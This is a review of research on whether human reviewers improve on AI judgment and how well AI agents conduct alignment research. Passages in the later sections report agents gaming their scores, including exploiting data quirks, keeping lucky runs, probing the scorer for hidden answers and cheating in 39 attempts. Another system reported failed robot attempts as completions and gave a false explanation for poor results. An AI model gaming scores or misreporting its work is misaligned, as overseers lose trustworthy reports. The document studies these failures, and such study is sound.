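Hundreds of experiments have compared people who work with AI to people who work alone. If the people with AI do better, the result is called augmentation. If they also do better than the AI alone, it is called synergy, which is harder to achieve. A laboratory whose AI is already better than its reviewers needs synergy to justify keeping them for accuracy, because augmentation shows only that the AI helps the reviewers.

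Researchers combine experiments that use different scales by converting each result to a measure called Hedges' *g*:

g = c × (average score of the team − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary, and *c* is a correction slightly below 1 that keeps differences from being overstated in small experiments. If the team averages 70 points, the AI alone averages 73.5 and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about −0.35. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

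*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (effect size −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average conceals a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, synergy was +0.46. Where the AI was better, it was −0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, shows the contrast:

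| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. If so, reviewers get worse at using an AI's advice as that advice becomes more valuable. The hypothesis fits the hotel reviews, where people working with the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

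The losses came mainly from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Synergy was −0.27 in decision tasks and +0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks could have been due to chance because it was based on only 34 results. In the recipe project, accepting or rejecting a finding is a decision task, while thinking of a new experiment is closer to a creation task.

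In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. The analysis is therefore good evidence against giving a less accurate person the final say, but much weaker evidence against using that person's knowledge in other ways. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the true figure could easily be negative because there were so few results.

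The negative average has other limits. The analysis left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone. Most experiments also measured overall accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people might be worth keeping if they prevented rare but very serious errors. The baseline is also a little too high, because it is the score of whichever did better in that experiment, people or AI, and luck tends to raise that score when the two are closely matched.

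### The 2026 update on generative AI

Most of those experiments used older AI systems that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) looked for the same pattern with generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, and augmentation averaged 0.53.

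Only 171 of those results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. Their average synergy was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). So the newer systems helped people about as much as the older ones had, and people working with them still did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work this way is a reasonable idea to test, but they call this part of their analysis exploratory. They compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some differences could be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

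The synergy figure comes from 54 experiments, whose results varied widely. Without eight unusual experiments, it shrinks to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that experiments that test the AI alone may not be typical, and that their agents could have missed or misread studies. They checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, using a model from another company, found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30. However, models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

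### How radiologists misweigh good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. The extra information made their assessments more accurate, but the predictions didn't on average. This result is more complicated than people losing accuracy beside a better AI because they ignore it or follow it blindly, though either could happen.

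This is surprising because the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, as Moehring explained in an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. The radiologists did move their assessments towards the AI's predictions, but they made two mistakes in using those predictions.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which does the most harm when the AI has detected something the radiologist missed. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

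A made-up case shows the effect of the second mistake. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a certain shadow is six times as likely to appear on the X-ray of a patient who has it as on the X-ray of one who doesn't. A radiologist sees the shadow and correctly puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%. The AI's estimate is also 40%, and it is based only on the same shadow. This gives her no new information, so she should stay at 40%. If she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice and arrives at 80%. Even if she also gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, she arrives at 62%, which is further from the correct 40% than her estimate without the AI.

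The radiologists' results fit this explanation. Seeing the AI's prediction made them more accurate when the AI was confident, especially that a patient was healthy, but less accurate when it was uncertain. A research lead could make the same mistake if she found a curve convincing and then took the agents' report, which relied on the same curve, as confirmation.

The balance between these mistakes seems to vary with the job. Moehring told Krass about an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone. Their main problem was overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own readings about right but neglected the AI's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment in which people neglected AI recommendations.

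These mistakes limit how long an AI can usefully remain an adviser. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats AI advice as independent when it isn't. If the AI knows mostly different things, at first she does better with its advice than either she or the AI does alone. As the AI improves, her misuse of its advice reduces accuracy more than her own knowledge increases it, and the AI does better alone. If the two know mostly the same things, having the AI advise her is never the best arrangement. In the model, the AI alone always does better eventually unless people get better at using its advice.

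Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best system gives most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. Radiologists would still have work, especially where they have information that the AI lacks.

Hospital records can show how radiologists respond to an AI, but it is harder to judge from the records whether the radiologists respond well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too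 crude a measure to show which explanation is correct.

### Correct answers that only people had

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's mistakes differ from an AI's on tasks that resemble overseeing AI. The 3,957 items included judging whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task. Three people recruited online answered each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. This answer was right on 62.5% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model.

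| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the AI would have scored 78.0%. If the people's mistakes had been independent of the AI's, people would have been right and the AI wrong on 21.7% of the items instead of 12.7%, and that person would have scored 87.0%. Shared mistakes therefore reduced the largest possible gain over the AI alone by about two-fifths.

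People were less accurate overall than either Sonnet or Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but on seven of the eight sets of items they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did. A laboratory that replaced its human reviewers with a second AI more accurate than they were could therefore lose some useful corrections.

The 78.0% figure needs care, because a perfect chooser makes any partner look useful. On yes-or-no questions, someone tossing a coin would be right on half of the AI's mistakes, and a perfect chooser would use those answers. Many of the items weren't yes-or-no questions, but the figure still includes lucky guesses as well as knowledge.

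Patterns in the disagreements are better evidence that people have knowledge the AI lacks. On household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people refused 63 tasks that Sonnet accepted, and they were right about 48 of them. On one set of questions about insider trading, Sonnet flagged deception in 35 cases where people didn't, and people were right in 31 of them. A laboratory could use such patterns without knowing the answers. But Shi and colleagues found them only after looking at the results, so someone would have to check that they hold for new items.

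Some of these corrections may not require people for long. On a set of questions about different cultures, people were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements in which Sonnet had marked several answers as true. But 93% of those questions had exactly one true answer, and a program that used this fact could avoid many of the mistakes without human help.

### Why choosing between them is so hard

Shi and colleagues tried helping people before they answered. In one method, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons for each. People's overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their answers became more like Sonnet's. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. Even someone who picked the correct answer whenever Sonnet offered it would have scored only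 about 72%.

In another method, Gemini broke each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Someone looking only at overall accuracy would miss that this help removed many of the corrections that made people worth asking.

The size of these effects is uncertain because Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned people to the methods at random. The assistants also couldn't search the web, as the models they represented could, so they were weaker than those models on some items. On one set of factual questions, people with Sonnet's suggestions did 26 points worse than people without help.

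The other approach was to collect answers from people and AI separately, then choose between them, usually by comparing how confident each was. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and partners. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better partner alone. When the partners were Sonnet and people working without help, the best rule gained about one point across all the test items. Choosing perfectly between their answers would have gained 12.

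Confidence was a poor guide because Sonnet was often highly confident when it was wrong. On 39 unsafe household tasks that people judged correctly, it gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer. A laboratory that sends only the AI's uncertain cases to a reviewer would miss mistakes like these. The earlier example assumed that the AI could identify its own weak cases, which is much of the difficulty.

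### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

A simple way to stop people from copying an AI is to ask for their answers first. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. They simulated it with people's answers from earlier experiments, on ten sets of cases including skin cancers, deepfakes and news headlines.

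On all ten sets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues found a pooled difference of 4.45 points. When people saw correct advice that contradicted their own answer, they followed it only 34% of the time. A second person who judged the case separately agreed with the AI in 71% of these cases.

But this compared the procedure with advised people, and on some sets the AI alone was still better. The procedure is effectively a majority vote among two people and an AI. If all their mistakes are independent and the AI is right 90% of the time, the vote beats the AI only if each person is right more than 75% of the time. With the reviewers from the earlier example, who are right 70% of the time, the vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

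The separate answers also showed that people and the AI made some of the same mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People who answered correctly and then saw the AI's wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, so they caught its mistakes more often than the second person did. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, so accepting its correct answers mattered more than catching its wrong ones. The result could be reversed where one missed error does far more harm than several false alarms.

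Another option is to show people the AI's evidence but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues call this a promising starting point, citing an earlier study in which it led people to rely on an AI more appropriately. It would suit the recipe project, where a reviewer could look at the logs and curves and record her own view before reading the agents' report.

### Knowledge that the AI may soon have

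Even a good way of combining human and AI judgments needs people to know something the AI doesn't. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. These people may have succeeded simply by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. The paper concludes that people probably helped because they knew things the model didn't, and that this advantage shrinks as models improve.

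In one set of experiments, people judged answers from an early version of GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped them when the model was wrong, but did not help overall. When people researched the model's answers online, they became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Extra checking might therefore make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

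Some human knowledge, such as facts that nobody has written down, should stay useful longer. But the laboratory could ask people to record these facts for the AI, and the reviewer would then be useful for the facts she reported rather than for her judgment of the result.

### How far this applies to AI research

The experiments support removing a reviewer's automatic final say where an AI is clearly more accurate and all errors are about equally serious. They don't show that people have nothing left to contribute, since people still gave many correct answers that the AI missed, and some of their disagreements with it followed patterns. But no method in these experiments has reliably used those answers and patterns to make better decisions than a stronger AI makes alone.

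Very few of the tasks were research. Most took minutes, had known answers and went to people with no special training. Unlike the people judging hotel reviews, a research lead has years of experience and can order another run when she doubts a result. But a hotel review is much easier to understand than the work of 30,000 agents. An OpenAI system that criticises computer code is one of the closer comparisons. Shi and colleagues report that it made individual people better at the task, but that people and the system together did no better than the system alone.

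In many of the experiments, the AI was also not much better than people. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which their screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect score leaves little room for improvement. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when the AI is right 99% of the time. The calculation with independent reviewers suggests that people could then add very little accuracy, unless they could recognise a few cases in which they were almost certainly right.

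A laboratory could use the same track record to certify an AI and to check whether its human reviewers add accuracy. In the example with three reviewers and a 90% accurate AI, all three disagree with the AI on about 6% of findings and are right in 59% of those cases. The laboratory would need about 4,500 findings to have a good chance of showing that this is better than a coin toss. It would learn sooner by looking for particular kinds of disagreement in which people are nearly always right, as they were on the questions about insider trading. If people are really right in 31 of every 35 such cases, a few dozen new ones would be enough to confirm it.

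## Whether AI research judgment is already better than human judgment

The argument against human review assumes that AI systems judge research more accurately than the people who review them. By autumn 2026 there was good evidence for this on problems where a program scores every attempt. There was much less evidence about choosing research questions, and agents still made serious mistakes interpreting their own results.

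### Nine agents and two researchers

The best-known evidence that AI research judgment is already better than human judgment comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem in alignment research: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

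In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. A small model labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and a model about eight times its size learned from those labels. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained with the method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

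Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. In the example, a model scoring 0.23 is right 64.6% of the time, and one scoring 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers only adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit any number of attempts for scoring, which let them keep whatever happened to do well on those test questions. But some of the gain was more general, since their best method also worked on maths and coding problems. Another worked on maths but not on code.

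Wen and colleagues also found, in development runs, that agents did worse when humans gave them a fixed sequence of research steps than when they had none. Agents following the sequence went straight from planning to a full experiment, even if the idea rested on an untested assumption. Without it, they first ran a quick, small test of the assumption, as an expert would. The researchers didn't confirm this at full scale. The finding is a reason not to dictate how agents work, but it is weak evidence about the effect of having a person judge only the finished result.

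### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared agents with a larger group of people in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour and posted the results where the other agents could see them.

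A program scored each method on three to five tests. For each test, it measured what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third would therefore score zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

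For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model on another test that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each proposal. Chen and colleagues then carried out the proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. No human proposal for three of the seven both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

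Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals. A single trial might have shown that a good idea needed gentler training. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would score about 13 points too high. And researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

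According to Anthropic's summary of the study, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. These figures should be compared with care, because the 85% is the average result of the agents' search over several runs, while the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals, good and bad. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

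The study is still good evidence that agents given a score to improve can find better methods in two days than experienced people can write down in eight hours. It doesn't show what those people could do if they also ran experiments. A laboratory may not care much, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and a researcher cost $150. The premise seems to hold for this kind of work, which includes choosing among the 400 small changes in the recipe project.

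### Who sets the direction

Both studies also tested whether agents do better when someone tells them where to start. In the weak-to-strong study, nine agents given different, loosely worded directions improved faster and reached a higher score than nine without assigned directions, which soon converged on a few approaches. More detailed guidance didn't help. When Claude wrote a large set of specific ideas in advance, many that sounded sensible failed, and agents wasted computing on them.

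The loose directions seem to have helped by adding variety, not because anyone knew which would work. Agents succeeded with many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so a research lead who shared those expectations and could veto directions would have blocked useful work. Wen and colleagues suggest that if only the final results count, research may need diversity more than taste. That is plausible when training a model takes less than two hours, as it did here, but much less so when a run occupies a large share of a laboratory's chips for six weeks.

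Chen and colleagues tested human direction more directly by comparing 30 runs that each started from one of the researchers' proposals with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a proposal had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but they could drop it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well.

They also compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks. Some teams had no human proposal, some shared one, and in others each agent had a different one. Over seven runs of each kind, the teams without human proposals finished highest, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Giving agents different proposals made the search more varied, but only for about the first 20 methods. The jailbreak result seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong result. The newer agents used a better model, shared a survey of earlier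 research, and received whole proposals instead of loose directions, and any of these changes could explain the difference.

These tests suggest that experienced people may no longer need to propose methods for problems like these. But they don't compare research with and without human ideas, because all the agents had read the same human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4%, although that comparison is based on single runs.

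People had also chosen the failures and the tests, and the usefulness of the agents' results depended on those tests because the agents improved whatever the score measured. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on another test of the same failure, and it made the model worse on a third.

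Neither study had agents decide which problem was worth solving, so neither shows that AI is already better than people at choosing research questions. In June, Anthropic still saw a large gap between Claude and people in making that choice.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Choosing a question well depends partly on predicting which ideas will work, and researchers have tested that skill separately. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked people and AI systems to read descriptions of two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two jailbreaking methods, and predict which had done better in published experiments. The main system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and able to search older papers.

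*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) covers a related skill, judging articles in fields such as management. The table gives the share of correct answers in both studies.

| Task | Majority of experts | General AI models | AI trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of AI research ideas | 48.9% | – | 64.4% |
| 1,585 pairs of AI research ideas | – | about 52% (GPT-4.1) | 77.0% |
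| Management articles | 41.6% | 31.1% | 59.2% |

Five experts judged the pairs on each topic, 45 pairs in all. Their majority answer was right on 22, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The best expert on each topic, identified after the results were in, would have raised the score to 27, and the trained system got 29. The system's lead over the best experts is tiny, and tossing a coin would do at least as well as the system about 4% of the time. The result on 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that the system can predict better than chance. It was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, whose results it couldn't have seen.

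The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and worked only from written descriptions. A research lead who can question the agents or order a small test may do better. But if the majority vote of five experts does no better than chance, she shouldn't be very confident when she approves or rejects an idea after only reading a proposal.

The general models did badly too. They were close to chance in both studies and less accurate than the experts on the management articles. So a laboratory can't assume that its research agents have this skill just because a specially trained system does.

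*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six more recent general models on their own ideas. The models read seven recent papers, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random choices would have, but Kanke couldn't show that these choices were better than taking the first experiment each model wrote. The auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, although only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper and weren't obvious. So the models produced many worthwhile experiments without showing much skill at picking the best ones. The auditors' judgments are uncertain, because the auditors were also AI models and may favour some of the same kinds of experiments.

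### When a good score misleads

Even when a program scores the work, someone has to judge whether a high score means the problem was solved. In the weak-to-strong study, agents raised their scores without solving the problem by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, keeping runs that scored well by chance, and using the scoring system to learn about hidden answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers tried to prevent them, the agents found new ones.

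This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because nobody could safely accept the agents' results at face value, but the people who designed the test also failed to foresee how it would go wrong. The August study, in which AI did much of the checking, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. They don't know how many cases the checks missed, and they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

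A score earned without cheating can also mislead. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading weak-to-strong methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they hadn't adapted the method well enough, but they also warn that agents' methods tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on. The 10% saving in the recipe project could disappear at full size for the same reason.

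A later trial on a large model was more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Its data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the Sonnet 5 agents had guided their search with the same automated audit that produced these scores, so the result is less independent than one from a hidden test.

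In the August study, all the reported methods passed the check on general abilities, yet on all ten failures the retrained model got worse at following precise instructions. Each drop was small enough to be chance, but if rises and drops were equally likely and the ten results were independent, all ten would be drops only about once in 1,000 times. Several results involve the same original model, so the pattern is more likely than that, but it is still suspicious.

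Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out only a collapse and could miss a 10-point drop, so someone deciding whether to use one of these methods would have to consider more than whether it passed. An AI could do that as well as a person could, but only if it looked at the ten results together.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to decide what would count as a good answer. They took one central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, chips for experiments and access to the web, but they couldn't see the papers. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

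The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches.

The agents misjudged what their early results meant, dropping their most ambitious ideas after tests too small to show whether the ideas worked. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other looked inside a model for signals that the model's data had changed. When several signals failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

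The AI reviewer that the agents ran on their own drafts never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the authors later identified. But it listed the worst flaws among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for thinking that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon. They also had no human team working under the same six-day limit, whereas the original authors had spent months on their papers.

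However, the agents had time and money left, and the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choices and reasoning, not to the number of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes.

This is the clearest evidence against extending the premise to open-ended research. Expert reviewers who had spent months on the same questions saw that the conclusions didn't follow, while the agents that had drawn them submitted the papers anyway. But few research leads are as well prepared as these reviewers were.

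Ordinary expert review is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. So an agent could judge its own results poorly and still do no worse than a reviewer who spends an afternoon on a paper.

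### Failures that agents didn't notice

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, describe similar failures in a system they built to automate research in more than ten fields. In Agon, some agents do the research and others look for faults in it. The paper lists 22 kinds of failure and classifies ten of them as invisible to every agent, meaning that only a person who knows the field and inspects all the work could find them.

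In one robotics project, the robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, and the system reported every attempt as a normal completion. In another case, an error in the code made a search favour the worst option at every step. When someone asked why the results were poor, the system gave a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the error. Sun and colleagues also say the system lacks the taste to distinguish an interesting negative result from a failed experiment.

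In the recipe project, a person who asks whether a result makes sense could catch mistakes like the robot's. Once somebody has noticed the problem, though, a program can count how often the robot touches its target, so the laboratory may not always need a person for this check. People are harder to replace when it comes to catching failures that nobody has seen before.

Sun and colleagues' evidence comes from experience with their own system, not from a controlled comparison. They don't report how often people caught these failures or missed them too. Their categories are also unsettled. For instance, they classify giving up after one failed experiment as visible to the system in one table and invisible in another. They call the boundary a snapshot and expect it to move as models improve.

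People also had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded at OpenAI. Those hours are an estimate of how long a person would take, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* and eWeek, although Fortune (2026) describes them as the agents' own working time.

The figure leaves out failed tasks, so agents completed a smaller share of tasks alone than it suggests. If agents succeeded at 60% of tasks and needed help with 55% of those successes, they would have completed 27% of all tasks without help.

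But none of these reports describes the interventions. A person may have noticed a false conclusion, which would be evidence of better judgment, or may only have granted access to a file. Some interventions may have been unnecessary or harmful. The figure shows that people were still closely involved in work of this length, but it doesn't show that they judged it better than the agents did.

### How far the trend supports the premise

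*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how quickly AI is improving at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, a skill it calls taste. It compared 20 models with 24 human experts. Each model planned experiments on a fixed problem while a separate agent wrote the code, so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. A model counts as having twice an expert's taste if it reaches the expert's score with half as much computing for its successive experiments.

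By this measure, the best models have doubled in skill about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This raises the improvement per year from about 1.8-fold to 16-fold. The recent rate is uncertain because it is based on less than a year of data. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to between about a 130-fold and a 5-fold improvement per year.

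Anthropic found similar evidence when it compared the next steps chosen by a model and by researchers in real research sessions. The model's choice was better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked one moment from each session, so the figures don't show whether the model would be better at guiding a whole project. They do suggest that researchers were already losing their advantage in choosing the next step.

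These trends support extending the premise from improving a score to planning experiments on a problem someone else has chosen. They offer weaker support for extending it to choosing the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn include picking interesting problems in their definition of research taste, but their test doesn't measure it. A model could become 16 times as efficient at cutting training costs without getting any better at recognising that the laboratory should be working on something else.

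There is no comparable trend to extrapolate for how well AI judges whether results mean what they seem to. Help Net Security reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents generally rose between January and July, but that was on well-defined tasks, which require a different skill. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents did better work when they could reason at length, but the main failures remained. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

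Progress could be fast if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, because companies could then train agents to produce work that the reviewers rate highly. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment kept rejecting the agents' papers, which is encouraging but limited evidence, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.
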